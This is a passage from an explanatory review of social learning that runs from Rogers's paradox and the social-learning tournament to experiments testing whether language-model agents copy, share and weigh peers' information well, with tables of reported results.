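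Let *p* be the share of copiers in the group and *q* the chance that a copier ends up with the right behaviour. A copier is right if the environment has stayed the same, which has probability 1 − *u*, and if the individual it copied was right. That individual was a lone learner with probability 1 − *p*, and so certainly right, or another copier with probability *p*, and so right with probability *q*. Once the group has settled down, this gives

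*q* = (1 − *u*) × [(1 − *p*) + *pq*]

and solving for *q* gives

*q* = (1 − *u*)(1 − *p*) / (1 − (1 − *u*)*p*)

If hardly anyone copies, *q* is close to 1 − *u*, because copiers get information that is only one generation old. If everyone copies, *q* is zero, because nobody observes the environment any more and the information they pass on is out of date.

A copier earns *qb* on average and a lone learner earns *b* − *c*, so copying spreads as long as *qb* is greater than *b* − *c*. It stops spreading when *q* = 1 − *c*/*b*. At that point both earn *b* − *c*, so the group's average is the same as if nobody had ever copied. Later authors call this Rogers's paradox.

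Suppose *b* is 10, *c* is 2 and *u* is 0.1. Individual learning then uses up a fifth of the benefit, and the environment changes about once every ten generations.

| Share of copiers | Chance that a copier is right | A copier earns | A lone learner earns | Group average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost 0% | 90% | 9.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| 33% | 86% | 8.6 | 8.0 | 8.2 |
| 56% | 80% | 8.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| 75% | 69% | 6.9 | 8.0 | 7.2 |
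| 100% | 0% | 0 | – | 0 |

The share of members who copy settles at 56%. The group would do slightly better if about a third copied, but that share isn't stable, because each member learning alone would do better by switching to copying. Copying therefore spreads until the group no longer gains from it.

Economists call this a free-rider problem. When nobody can keep the results of a search private, each individual searches less and relies on others to search, so the group searches less than would be best for it. The review *Social learning and exploration–exploitation dilemma in decision-making* (2026) reports only mixed support for this from experiments with people, although several found that people explored less in groups than alone.

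I am most struck by how little the group's average in the model responds to changes that ought to affect it. If the environment changes once in a hundred generations instead of once in ten, the share of copiers rises from 56% to 96%, but the average is still 8.0. If copying takes away 5% of the benefit instead of being free, the share falls from 56% to 41%, and the average is still 8.0. Only a change in the value of the right behaviour or in the cost of individual learning would change the average.

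Rogers's payoffs differ a little. His snerdwumps have only two behaviours, the wrong one lowers the payoff by as much as the right one raises it, and after a disturbance each is equally likely to be right. An outdated behaviour therefore has an average payoff of zero, so the formula is the same. The result also holds in a somewhat more realistic model. *When does selection favor learning from the old?* (2022) added age classes to the population, and pure copying still did not raise average fitness (roughly, the number of offspring) above that of lone learners.

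Rogers thought that if human culture does help, the reason must be something the model leaves out, and he listed four candidates. In the model, copiers do not favour successful individuals or useful behaviours, nobody improves on what they copied, and nobody decides how to learn based on how good the available information is.

### Copying with a check

Most replies to Rogers address one of these omissions. Laland (2004) concluded from the theoretical work that indiscriminate copying does not raise average fitness. For copying to raise it, either some individuals must consistently produce information by learning on their own, or, more realistically, everyone must copy selectively and sometimes sample the environment themselves.

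Boyd and Richerson (1996), in *Why Culture is Common, but Cultural Evolution is Rare*, analysed one selective rule. A learner looks at *n* random members of the previous generation. If one of them has the skill that suits the current environment, the learner copies it, and otherwise it tries to learn the skill alone, which works with probability δ. If copying itself is free but the mental capacity for it costs *K*, this rule beats learning alone when

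[1 − (1 − δ)<sup>*n*</sup>] × (1 − *u*) × [(1 − δ)*b* + *c*] > *K*

The first factor is the chance that at least one of *n* lone learners has the skill, and the second is the chance that the skill is still useful. The third is the copier's gain, the benefit it might have failed to get alone plus the cost it avoids. With *n* = 3, δ = 0.5 and the earlier values of *b*, *c* and *u*, the left side is about 5.5, so the capacity is worth having if it costs less than that.

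When the condition holds, these learners do better than lone learners no matter how common they become. Unlike Rogers's copiers, which pass on outdated behaviour without noticing, they go back to learning alone when they see nobody with a useful skill. The rule depends on learners being able to recognise a useful skill.

A learner that can't tell in advance whether copying will help may still be able to judge the result. Enquist, Eriksson and Ghirlanda (*Critical social learning*, 2007) proposed copying first and learning alone only if the result is unsatisfactory. They found that this strategy always beats pure copying and typically beats pure individual learning. It also resists invasion by other strategies unless copying is very inaccurate, the environment changes very fast, or copying uses far more resources than learning alone.

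In the numerical example, a group that follows this rule earns 9.8 on average instead of 8.0 if the check is perfect and doesn't reduce the payoff. Everyone in the previous generation ended up with the right behaviour, so a copied behaviour is wrong only when the environment has just changed. Agents learn alone only in that case, which reduces their payoff by 2.

The result depends heavily on how often copiers notice that a behaviour is wrong. If they never reject a right behaviour and notice half of the wrong ones, the average falls to 8.9. If they notice only a fifth of the wrong ones, it falls to 7.0, which is worse than if nobody had copied. Copying breaks even when they notice about 31% of them.

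### Copying that makes learning cheaper

In *Why Does Culture Increase Human Adaptability?* (1995), Boyd and Richerson found more generally that Rogers's result holds as long as the only benefit of copying is avoiding the effort of learning. Copying can raise the group's average payoff if it makes individual learning easier or more accurate. For example, if learners who start from a copied behaviour lose 1 unit of payoff instead of 2 in finding the right one, and everyone learns this way, everyone ends up with a payoff of 9.

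Learners who improve on what they copied can also pass the improvement on. Over many generations this can produce skills that nobody could work out alone, and then we can't assume that a lone learner always finds the right behaviour. In the 1820s, an epidemic among the Polar Inuit of northwest Greenland killed the older people who knew how to make the group's tools (Boyd, Richerson and Henrich, 2011, *The cultural niche*). The survivors remembered kayaks, fishing spears, and bows and arrows, but could not make them, and went without them for about 40 years. When Inuit from Baffin Island arrived around 1862, the Polar Inuit adopted the tools immediately.

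The population also shrank during those decades and grew afterwards, but this is weaker evidence because an epidemic and the arrival of newcomers can affect a population in other ways. The Polar Inuit's immediate adoption of the tools is harder to explain if they could have reinvented them with reasonable effort.

### The social-learning tournament

Theorists had studied only a handful of simple copying rules. To test many more, Rendell and colleagues ran a tournament (*Why Copy Others?*, 2010) that offered €10,000 for the best strategy in a simulated world and received 104 entries. Jha and colleagues later adapted the tournament's rules for language models.

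The world was a slot-machine problem with 100 behaviours. Most paid little and a few paid a lot, and each payoff could change at random from one round to the next. A population of 100 simulated individuals lived in it, and in each round every individual made one of three moves:

- Innovate: learn the exact payoff of a random behaviour that the individual didn't know.
- Observe: see a behaviour that someone else was performing, and its payoff, with some risk of error in both.
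- Exploit: perform a known behaviour and collect its payoff.

Each move took one round, so copying took as long as innovating, and neither earned a payoff. Individuals died with probability 1/50 per round. Those with higher average payoffs were more likely to be the parent of the replacement, which usually inherited its parent's strategy. A strategy's score was its average share of the population in the last quarter of the simulation. Strategies first competed in pairs, and the best ten then competed together under many different conditions.

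The winner was *discountmachine*, entered by Daniel Cownden and Timothy Lillicrap. When it learned, it almost always observed. It also discounted old information. If it had learned *i* rounds ago that a behaviour paid *w*, it estimated the current payoff as

*w*(1 − *p*)<sup>*i*</sup> + *m*(1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*i*</sup>)

where *p* is now the estimated chance that a payoff changes in any one round, and *m* is the estimated average payoff of all behaviours. Suppose a behaviour paid 20 when the individual learned it, the average is 5 and payoffs change with probability 5%. After ten rounds the estimate is 14, and after fifty it is about 6. The runner-up used the same formula, and no other finalist did.

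Good strategies also spent few rounds learning, mostly when payoffs had just dropped. When Rendell and colleagues rewrote *discountmachine* so that it could learn only by innovating, it finished last among the finalists.

This success surprised the organisers, because copying often wasted a round. In the first stage, 53% of observations added nothing to the observer's repertoire, mostly because it already knew the behaviour it saw. Copying still worked because individuals performed the best behaviour they knew. If the average behaviour has a payoff of 5, innovating yields 5 on average, but watching someone who performs the best of three randomly discovered behaviours yields about 9.2. The observer benefits from the other's selection without having to judge anyone's skill. When Rendell and colleagues removed this selection from the simulation, copying did poorly.

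### What happened to the group

Copying could raise a population's average payoff, but only if its members copied well. In simulations with the ten finalists, average payoffs were only slightly higher in populations where copying made up more of the learning, with a correlation of 0.16. Among poorly performing strategies, the correlation was −0.71.

Rendell and colleagues also ran populations in which everyone used the same strategy. The better a strategy had done in the tournament, the lower the average payoff of its population generally was. Some lower-ranked strategies, used alone, achieved higher average payoffs than the population in which all ten competed. Pure copiers can invade a population that mixes copying with innovating, because they can exploit its discoveries. As with the snerdwumps, the way of learning that spreads isn't the best one for the group.

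In Rogers's model, a population of pure copiers gets no payoff. The tournament's pure copiers avoided this because they sometimes observed one behaviour and learned a different one by mistake, which brought new behaviours into the population without anyone innovating. Without these errors, strategies that relied only on copying could not keep average payoffs high. *Discountmachine* still won the tournament when copying was free of errors, because its rivals continued to innovate.

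Rendell, Boyd and colleagues (2011), in *How copying affects the amount, evenness and persistence of cultural knowledge*, tracked the behaviours that at least one individual knew and those that at least one was performing. Once copying made up more than about 70% of learning, the population generally knew all 100 behaviours, but most individuals performed only one or two. Knowledge also lasted much longer than the individuals who held it, sometimes for hundreds of generations.

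These are correlations across simulations in which several things varied at once, though the researchers think copying probably caused the increase in knowledge. They see a large stock of unused knowledge as an advantage because it lets a population switch behaviours quickly when payoffs change. But the stock depends on new behaviours, and knowledge collapsed to almost nothing in simulations with neither copying errors nor innovation.

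People also stay close to the best current solution. *Innovation and cumulative culture through tweaks and leaps in online programming contests* (2018) examined contests in which entrants could read and reuse earlier entries. Half of all entries were more than 90% similar to the current leader by the study's index, and only 3.8% of entries had at least half of their lines new.

### Who should see whose work

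Crowding around the best current solution hurts a group when no small change would improve that solution but much better ones exist. This can happen in many problems because their parts interact. Researchers picture such a problem as a landscape with many hills, where height stands for quality and a searcher who only walks uphill can get stuck on a low hill.

Suppose one searcher is at height 60 on a hill that peaks at 70, another is at height 40 on a hill that peaks at 100, and each can climb 10 per round. If everyone sees everyone else and copies the best, the second searcher moves to the lower hill in the first round, and the group ends up at 70. If information spreads slowly, the second searcher can keep climbing its own hill, reaching 70 after three rounds and 100 after six, and the others can then copy the higher position.

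Lazer and Friedman (2007), in *The Network Structure of Exploration and Exploitation*, simulated groups searching for solutions on landscapes with many hills. Each searcher copied its best-performing contact if that contact was doing better, and otherwise tried a small change of its own. Well-connected groups improved faster at first, but sparsely connected groups, such as searchers in a line who saw only their neighbours, found better solutions in the long run.

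Mason and Watts (2012) found the opposite with people in *Collaborative Learning in Networks*. Groups of 16 players searched a map for oil over 15 rounds, and each player saw the choices and earnings of three others. The groups differed only in how their players were connected, which determined how many steps information needed to cross the group. Groups where it needed fewer steps did better, although Mason and Watts had designed the map to favour groups where information spread more slowly.

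The results may differ partly because Mason and Watts's experiment lasted only 15 rounds, and Lazer and Friedman's well-connected groups also led early on. Another difference is that Lazer and Friedman fixed the copying rule, while Mason and Watts let the players decide when to copy.

In *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance*, Barkoczi and Galesic (2016) simulated groups with different copying rules. Sparse networks performed better when searchers copied the contact with the highest payoff, but well-connected networks performed better when they copied the solution most common among their contacts. A plausible reason is that copying the majority already slows the spread of an early leading solution, which preserves variety. Groups that copy this way therefore need sparse connections less and need more help spreading good solutions.

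Copying the best member worked best on simple tasks, where there is little danger of getting stuck, and copying the majority of a small sample worked best on complex ones. The simulations show that the copying rule can reverse the effect of the network, but not that Mason and Watts's players followed the majority.

In *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups*, Derex and Boyd (2016) had people build up solutions step by step, and the best solutions required combining results from different lines of development. In fully connected groups, participants copied whoever was most successful, and the variety of solutions fell sharply. Partially connected groups of the same size kept more variety and reached complex solutions that the fully connected groups never produced.

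Sparse connections help most when searchers copy the current leader and the best solution is hard to reach from the one the leader has. If the problem is simple or time is short, the delay in spreading solutions mostly hurts the group. Complete isolation is even worse when a group can't recreate what it lacks, as the Polar Inuit found.

Groups may also be able to keep their variety without restricting who sees whom. *Cultural diversity and wisdom of crowds are mutually beneficial and evolutionarily stable* (2021) starts from the observation that pooling opinions works best when people form them independently, which copying undermines. In its model, individuals benefit from being listened to, and they prefer to listen to original opinions because these add more information. Holding an unusual opinion is then an advantage, so variety can persist even though everyone learns from others. But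 the model relies on a reward for being heard, which neither Rogers's snerdwumps nor the individuals in the tournament received.

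## Whether language-model agents copy well when the choice is theirs

The individuals in the social-learning tournament followed fixed programs that entrants had written. A language-model agent has to decide for itself whether to copy, whom to copy and whether the copy is better than what it already has, and each decision uses tokens. Jha and colleagues ran two main experiments on these decisions. In the first, agents could copy options but not improve them. In the second, agents wrote, copied and revised skills.

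### Ten agents and 25 slot machines

The first experiment adapts the tournament to 25 slot machines with fixed average payouts. A typical machine pays about 1 per pull, and the best of 25 pays about 3.8. Ten agents play for 100 rounds. In each round, an agent may look at one peer's previous machine and its payout before pulling a machine. Unlike in the tournament, copying doesn't take up a whole round, but all of an agent's reasoning in a round has to fit into 4,096 tokens. Unused tokens don't carry over, and an agent that runs out before it pulls earns nothing that round.

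To check that peers had something worth copying, Jha and colleagues first tested a simple rule that uses no language model. The solo version adds a bonus to machines the agent has rarely tried, like the rule for balancing exploration and exploitation described at the start. In the social version, the agent applies the same idea twice, first to choose the most promising source of information and then to choose a machine. The sources are itself and its nine peers, with a slight initial preference for itself. If it picks a peer, it adds that peer's last result to its own records before choosing a machine.

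Over 100 rounds, the social version earned 25.7 more per agent than the solo version, far more than chance would typically produce (the standard error was 2.9). The solo version was doing almost as well by the end, so the gain came mainly from finding good machines sooner. The gain persisted when payouts changed every 25 rounds and weakened when they changed every 10.

The language models did not do as well. Each figure below compares agents that could see their peers with agents that ran the same model but could not.

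| Effect of seeing peers | Qwen3-14B | Ministral-3-14B | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward per round at equal tokens | +0.14 ± 0.33 | +0.37 ± 0.34 | −1.24 ± 0.45 |
| Total reward over 100 rounds | +1.5% | +4.0% | −20.7% |
| Reward per token | −29.6 ± 13.4% | −41.8 ± 11.6% | −51.9 ± 7.8% |

None of the three models clearly did better with peers when token use was equal. GPT-OSS did worse with peers than without, although the gap in the first row is not statistically significant after correcting for testing three models. All three earned 30% to 52% less reward per token with peers, but only the drop for GPT-OSS is statistically significant. For Qwen and Ministral, the reward hardly changed, and reward per token fell mostly because the social agents used more tokens.

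### Too little search and too much deliberation

The agents mostly copied good machines. When a GPT-OSS agent pulled a machine it had learned about from a peer, that machine was better than the best one it had found alone in 93.2% of the cases that allow a comparison. But once the agents could see a good machine, they converged on it and stopped trying others, so social GPT-OSS populations soon used far fewer machines than solo ones. As in Rogers's paradox, copying helped the agent that copied, but the group made fewer discoveries.

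The other problem was that some agents reasoned for so long about whether and whom to copy that they ran out of tokens before pulling a machine. Qwen's social agents completed a pull in 81.0% of rounds, compared with 98.1% for its solo agents.

Jha and colleagues then tested a fix for each problem in both social and solo populations. The first fix reserved half of the 4,096 tokens for the pull, which raised the completion rate of Qwen's social agents by 19.5 percentage points. The second blocked copying in a random 15% of turns and made the agent pull a machine that it had neither tried nor seen a peer try. With this fix, GPT-OSS's social agents used 1.3 more distinct machines.

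Both repairs worked as intended, but neither gave social agents a reliable lead over solo agents with the same repair. With reserved tokens, Qwen and Ministral did slightly better with peers than alone, while GPT-OSS still did worse with peers. Forced search raised the reward of Ministral's solo agents by 1.03 per round and that of its social agents by only 0.33. It also made the social agents miss more pulls. Their completion fell by 12.1 points, compared with 3.6 for the solo agents.

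A shortage of discoveries can't be the whole explanation. Ten agents that spend 15% of their turns on unfamiliar machines try them 150 times in total, or about six times for each of the 25 machines. The population had the information, but the agents still had to find it, weigh it against their own results and decide when to stop looking. Jha and colleagues conclude that this weighing is a separate skill. But they applied the repairs one at a time, so a population with both might do better.

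In a side experiment with practically unlimited options, agents of all three models discovered far fewer options on their own when they could see peers. GPT-OSS still earned 0.82 more per round with peers than without (standard error 0.47), so narrow search doesn't always hurt in the short run. In another side experiment, agents chose among eight written procedures for scheduling jobs. When a simple rule chose the procedure and the language model only carried it out, scores rose in five of six combinations of model and access to peers. This suggests that the models' choices were a weak point, although the rule also saved the tokens a model would have used to choose.

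### Copying skills that agents can rewrite

An agent that copies a peer's choice of slot machine gains only what the peer already had, because a slot machine can't be improved. The second experiment removes this limit by using skills that agents can revise. Its agents worked on IFBench, a benchmark in which a program checks whether an answer satisfies every constraint in the instructions, such as formatting rules. In each of 49 rounds, an agent could revise one of its skills, re-score a skill, leave its skill library unchanged or, in the social populations, copy the skill a peer had last used. It then used a skill of its choice on a task.

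Jha and colleagues ran six populations of five agents in each condition, with two larger models. They tested the skills on 200 tasks the agents had not seen. Accuracy is the percentage of answers that satisfied every constraint.

| | GPT-OSS-120B | GLM-5.3-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Social advantage at equal tokens (points) | +0.14 ± 0.35 | +0.98 ± 0.85 |
| Difference averaged over all rounds (points) | +0.19 ± 0.59 | +1.31 ± 0.61 |
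| Difference in the last round (points) | −0.58 ± 0.88 | +0.95 ± 1.15 |
| Share of rounds spent copying | 35.9% | 8.4% |
| Independent lineages at the end, social | 1 | 2.33 |
| Independent lineages at the end, solo | 4.83 | 5 |

At equal tokens, neither model shows a clear social advantage. The result for GPT-OSS is close to zero, with a 95% range of about −0.8 to +1.0 points. The range for GLM is much wider, about −1.2 to +3.2 points, so the experiment can't exclude a social advantage of about three points for that model. That would be half of the roughly six points that revising skills alone added to each model's accuracy in an earlier check.

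GLM's agents learned somewhat sooner with peers, but the solo agents caught up by the end, as with Tan's hunters. GPT-OSS's agents copied more than a third of the time and mostly saved tokens. Part of that saving comes from the design, which requires a test on 100 examples for every new revision but not for a copied skill.

The last two rows show how many separate lineages the five skills in use come from. A lineage is an agent's first revision of the starting file and every later version that grew out of it. The solo agents ended with about five lineages, one each. In the social populations, almost everything descended from one or two early revisions. These agents did build on each other's work, since 83% of GPT-OSS's final skills and 57% of GLM's had been revised, copied and then revised again at least once.

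This loss of variety did not reduce accuracy within 49 rounds. It could do so later if the surviving lineages can't easily reach the best solutions, but the experiment was too short to show that.

#### When to copy

When free to choose, GLM's agents copied mostly in the early rounds. Jha and colleagues tested whether early copying explained why GLM learned faster. They made every agent copy exactly four times, either all within the first ten rounds or once in each quarter of the run, and let it choose which peer to copy. For GLM, spreading the copies out led to a final accuracy 2.42 ± 0.46 points higher than copying early, and 3.00 ± 1.13 points higher than learning alone. For GPT-OSS, spreading them out was also better than copying early, by 1.23 ± 1.28 points, but that difference could be chance.

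This is probably because peers had produced little to copy early on. Of the skills GLM's agents copied early, 21% were still the file everyone started with, compared with 4% when they copied throughout.

The 3.00-point gain is the study's best result for copying, but the researchers set when the agents copied. When GLM's agents chose their own times to copy, they finished only 0.95 points above the solo agents. The 3.00 points are also a difference in final accuracy, not in accuracy at equal token use.

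#### Whom to copy

The agents mostly copied the peers at the top of the list, both early and late in the run. Those peers had no better scores than the rest. The first peer scored 0.11 points below the others' average for GPT-OSS and 0.47 points below for GLM, both within the margin of error. Because the order of the list never changed, the agents may have had a habit of picking the first name or a preference for particular peers.

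Jha and colleagues also replaced the model's decisions with two simple rules. One was the source-picking rule from the slot-machine game, and the other picked at random between revising and copying a particular peer. Agents following these rules used 76% to 78% fewer learning tokens than a solo agent whose search program made all the decisions, and their final accuracy was within about one point of the solo agent's.

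The large saving is easy to explain if the random rule gives equal odds to an agent's own skills and to each of its four peers, because the agent then copies in four rounds out of five and skips most of the resource-intensive tests. With the same number of tokens, the rules scored 0.6 to 3.3 points above the solo program, but only one of the four differences was statistically significant, and that test did not correct for multiple comparisons. Choosing a peer by its record was no better than choosing one at random. Copying had spread the same few skills through the population, so the peers' scores differed by only 0.2 to 0.3 points.

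### Copies of one model start in the same place

He, Kuhlman and Deng (2026), in *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments*, repeated Mason and Watts's search for oil with language-model agents running GPT-OSS-120B as the players. They kept the group size, the number of rounds and the three neighbours each player could see, but used a map of 101 by 101 cells. They ran 480 games on eight networks and compared the agents with Mason and Watts's human players and with two statistical programs, which fit a smooth surface to the payoffs seen so far and search where it looks promising or uncertain.

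The agents chose the exact centre of the grid in 7,677 of 7,680 first moves, so in nearly every game the sixteen agents learned the payoff of only one cell when they could have learned sixteen. The instructions described each agent as one of several in a network but did not mention the first move.

He and colleagues then added one sentence asking each agent to choose its first cell at random. This raised the average payoff by 9.4 points out of 100, more than three times the difference between the best and the worst network. Mason and Watts had found that groups do better when information has fewer steps to travel. That result was absent when all the agents started at the centre, but it reappeared once they started in different places.

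| | Copying rate | Average distance between players in the last round | Correlation between copying and payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, default instructions | 77% | 2 to 3 cells | 0.25 |
| Language model, random first move | 86% | 2 to 3 cells | 0.42 |
| Statistical programs | 74% to 75% | 2 to 3 cells | 0.87 to 0.90 |
| People | 54% | 10 cells | 0.69 |

The language-model agents copied more than people did and bunched together much faster. The statistical programs copied about as often as the default agents and bunched together just as tightly, but they found the peak in 91% to 99% of games, compared with 62% to 76% for language models with a random first move and 25% to 54% for those without one. Heavy copying is therefore harmless if the group has explored enough before it settles.

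The last column needs careful interpretation because an agent counts as copying if it picks a cell within three cells of a neighbour's previous choice. A group that finds the peak and stays there therefore counts as copying heavily and also earns a lot, which inflates the correlation for any player who finds the peak often. The weak correlation for the language models could mean that they copied without regard to payoff, as He and colleagues suggest, or that their groups often settled away from the peak. The human players also searched different maps, so their payoffs are not comparable with the agents'.

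Anthropic saw 18 agents pick the same branch name, and it saw the same uniformity in looser tasks. In a writing workshop that gave no guidance on subject, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When each agent in a swarm was told to build something impressive, more than half built either a ray tracer, which renders images by following rays of light, or a compiler that can compile itself. Although the agents could talk to each other, those with similar projects ran into similar failures.

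Uniformity can also damage a shared system. When Anthropic gave agents a job queue with limited capacity and no way to coordinate, the agents checked it up to 30 times a second. In one run, they sent 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117. Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more, because they will have different histories and often run on different models.

Uniformity limits collective learning in a simpler way. If five coding agents all begin by searching `billing` for a bug, they will produce nearly identical notes, so copying one another's notes will add almost nothing.

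### Deciding what to tell the others

In the experiments so far, agents could see their peers' work automatically. In other settings, an agent has to choose to share something. Eichhorn, Schirmer and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier LLM Agents Voluntarily Communicate (Similar to Human Social Learning)*, tested 13 models from five developers on this choice. In each run, five copies of one model each had to predict the values of the same eight hidden mathematical functions, and each could look up the true value at only eight points per function. They weren't told the functions were the same, and each agent's score depended only on its own predictions.

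In half of the runs, the instructions mentioned a message board but did not mention other agents or suggest using the board. A group that pooled its observations would have up to 40 data points per function instead of eight. Perfect predictions score 1, and answering zero every time scores about 0.5.

| Model | Score without the board | Messages per run | Change with the board |
|---|---|---|---|
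| Gemini 4 Argon | 0.629 | 28.5 | +0.315 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.652 | 27.7 | +0.113 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.679 | 35.4 | +0.104 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.582 | 7.1 | +0.023 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.600 | 6.9 | +0.015 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.617 | 4.8 | +0.012 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.583 | 8.2 | 0.000 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.577 | 0 | +0.001 |

Three models gained substantially from the board, by more than they differed in individual skill. Argon scored below Sol and Astra without the board and well above both with it. Opus 5.5, Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna posted nothing. Fable's agents usually checked an empty board, solved the problem alone and posted a final summary that few of the others read.

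Eichhorn and colleagues point to timing to explain why Argon gained three times as much as Sol, a difference that the number of messages doesn't explain. In one run, an Argon agent asked the others to hold their lookups, and the group waited for its first results before dividing up the remaining points. In an Astra run on the same functions, the agents shared results only after each had used seven of its eight lookups. This explanation rests on a few transcripts, but it makes sense because agents can't redirect lookups they have already used.

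The researchers also asked whether the agents, like people and other animals, rely on others more when learning alone is hard and when the others face the same problem. The results fit the second condition reasonably well. All four communicating models in that test posted more, on average, when they had functions in common, although the effect was statistically clear only for Astra and, at some lookup limits, for Sol. But the best communicators, Sol and Astra, posted most with eight or 16 lookups, not with four, when they needed help most. With four, their conversations often stayed at general requests for advice and they gained little. With 32 lookups, the gains largely disappeared, as one would expect.

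Some agents communicate even without a board. In another test, Eichhorn and colleagues left a note in a shared folder in which an invented agent asked for data. They did not tell the agents about the folder or the note. Sol and Astra agents wrote messages there in every run with four or eight lookups. Luna agents wrote none, although 149 of the 150 had found the note. When the folder was empty, no agent of any model tried to make contact.

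These gains were measured at equal numbers of lookups, the scarce resource, not at equal numbers of tokens. Reading and posting used tokens but carried no other penalty, and no agent had a reason to mislead another. The agents kept nothing from one run to the next, so the experiment tests whether they pool information during a task, as Tan's hunters did when they told each other what they could see, and not whether they get better at later tasks.

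### When one member holds the deciding fact

Agents can also communicate freely and still ignore the most useful message. Anthropic designed its group-decision test to reveal this failure, and only the best model's groups usually chose correctly. The groups made decisions such as whom to hire or which property to buy. As in Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's test of debate, the facts that all the agents knew favoured the wrong option, and only one agent knew each decisive fact. A group could succeed only if agents realised that their private facts were important and the others gave those facts more weight than the apparent consensus.

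Human groups have the same weakness. They spend most of a discussion on what everyone already knows, and members either don't mention what only they know or don't press it once the group seems to agree. The pattern is not specific to Anthropic's models. *Consilience* (2026) describes HiddenBench, a set of 65 such tasks on which groups of language models repeated many of the failures seen in people.

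The same can happen to a lesson. If four of the coding agents have each written that the missing-module error is a bug in `billing`, and the fifth writes that `core` needs to be built first, an agent that counts notes will believe the four. Simply trusting lone voices more won't solve this. Anthropic also tested agents that received reports from four scouts, one of which regularly lied, and many of the models relied on the liar too much. Being more sceptical of everyone will help an agent on that test but hurt it on the one with hidden facts, and being more trusting will do the reverse, so the agent has to judge whom to trust about what.

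### A limit of the models or of the experiments

Jha and colleagues' negative results could come from how language models behave or from how the experiments were set up. The agents in the slot-machine game used small open models with 14 to 20 billion parameters, all agents in a population used the same model, and the skill study used one benchmark.

In the slot-machine game, the weakness lay in how the models used information from their peers, since the simple rule had the same information and gained from it. Uniform populations are not enough to explain the result, because the rule gained even among ten identical players. Luck in the payouts was enough to make their choices differ.

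Choi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?*, found a similar weakness in stronger models. An agent had to pass 50 arithmetic questions to one of two peers, one right 60% of the time and the other 50%. Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4 and GPT-5 typically settled on one peer within a few rounds, and in many runs it was the worse one. However, always choosing the worse peer loses only about five correct answers in 50, and 50 questions are too few to tell the peers apart reliably. A larger test gives stronger evidence. Ten agents had different documents and had to find out which peer had the relevant one. Agents instructed to balance exploring and exploiting did worse than agents that chose peers at random. A rule that adds a bonus for peers an agent knows little about did better than both.

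So prompting agents to explore doesn't reliably fix the problem, although one concrete sentence helped a great deal in He's experiment. That may be because the sentence specified exactly what to do, while Choi's instructions left the judgement to the agents.

Training may also help. In *s3*, Jha, Faria and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train groups of four agents to decide for themselves when to send and read messages. Their models had only 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, far fewer than those in the slot-machine game. In one task, each agent held a private number and the group had to list all of them in order. When every agent was rewarded for the group's success, the groups succeeded 93% of the time. When each agent was rewarded only for its own correct list, they succeeded 13% of the time, because the agents learned to wait for the others' numbers and eventually stopped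 sending their own.

The second task was to find the exit of a maze, which any agent could do alone. Six agents that could exchange messages beat the best of six agents trained alone by about seven percentage points, with the same token allowance per agent. Sharing the reward instead of giving it individually made no significant difference here, since a report from a peer helps every agent find the exit. Both results come from a single training run per condition, but they show that a small model can learn to share information well, and that the slot-machine agents did not fail simply because they were small.

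Larger models can also gain without extra training if the harness tells them how to copy. In *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026) had teams of Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents play ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games without instructions. Each agent had to claim an approach that no teammate had claimed, adopt a teammate's approach only after seeing a clearly better result, and then keep at least one variation of its own. These requirements are close to the rules recommended in social learning theory.

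Teams of five solved 8.0% of the games, while the best of five independent agents solved 2.2%. Matching the team took about 33 independent agents and 4.9 times as many tokens. The team's advantage came from four of the 25 games, and the independent agents were ahead until each agent had used about 400,000 tokens. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, where agents often can't tell whether a partial solution is an improvement, teams of two did no better than two separate attempts. Park and colleagues think that communication helps when agents have enough tokens to make up for those used in coordinating and a clear score for judging a teammate's result.

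That condition may also explain part of the difference between the skill study and the ARC-AGI-3 result. Jha's agents did have a score for each skill, but it came from the same 100 examples that every agent trained on, and it only loosely predicted performance on new tasks. In the social GPT-OSS populations, the share of constraints satisfied rose by 9.0 points on the training examples and only 2.0 on the new ones. An agent that copied the highest-scoring skill was therefore often copying one that fitted the training examples unusually well. Agents with different jobs could also give each other information from tasks the copier hadn't seen, which is one of the main benefits of copying, but these agents had all seen the same examples.

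The evidence suggests that the models tested by Jha and colleagues were poor at deciding when and whom to copy, and that the design of the skill study left them less to gain from copying than agents with different experience would have had. Their poor judgment is probably not permanent, because simple rules, training and detailed instructions all improved on the models' own choices, and the best models of late 2026 already make good use of a message board without being told to. But these successes all involve agents that share information during a single task. No experiment so far has tested whether the strongest models, choosing for themselves, write and copy lasting skills well enough to beat isolated agents at equal cost.

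Copying seems most likely to help in groups that mix stronger and weaker models. GPT-4.1 gained nine points on one benchmark from skills that a stronger model had written, but in that study the researchers decided who copied whom. When Choi and colleagues put GPT-5 in a group with three much smaller models and let it choose whom to consult, it picked the same model in 294 of 297 interactions.

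## When a lesson from one agent is wrong for another

An agent can copy an honest lesson that worked for the agent that wrote it and still end up worse off. In the shared repository, a lesson may depend on its author's model or tools, be out of date, or contradict what another agent learned. Another agent may also be changing the code that the lesson describes while the author is still writing it down.

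### Lessons that depend on the author's model or tools

Suppose the fifth agent's note about `core` includes the exact command it ran, which calls a compiler installed only on its machine. Another agent that copies the command gets an error and may wrongly conclude that `core` cannot be built.

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler et al., 2026) describes such a case. An agent called Doug had worked out, with human help, how to download research papers, and the researchers asked it to teach another agent, Mira. Both ran Claude Opus 4.6, but on separate machines, and Mira's had no browser. When Mira used Doug's command, the website returned a test meant to block automated visitors instead of the paper, which Doug had downloaded earlier that day. The two agents compared their machines, and another address that Doug suggested worked. This is a single anecdote, and Mira could ask the lesson's author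 what was different, which most readers of a shared store can't do.

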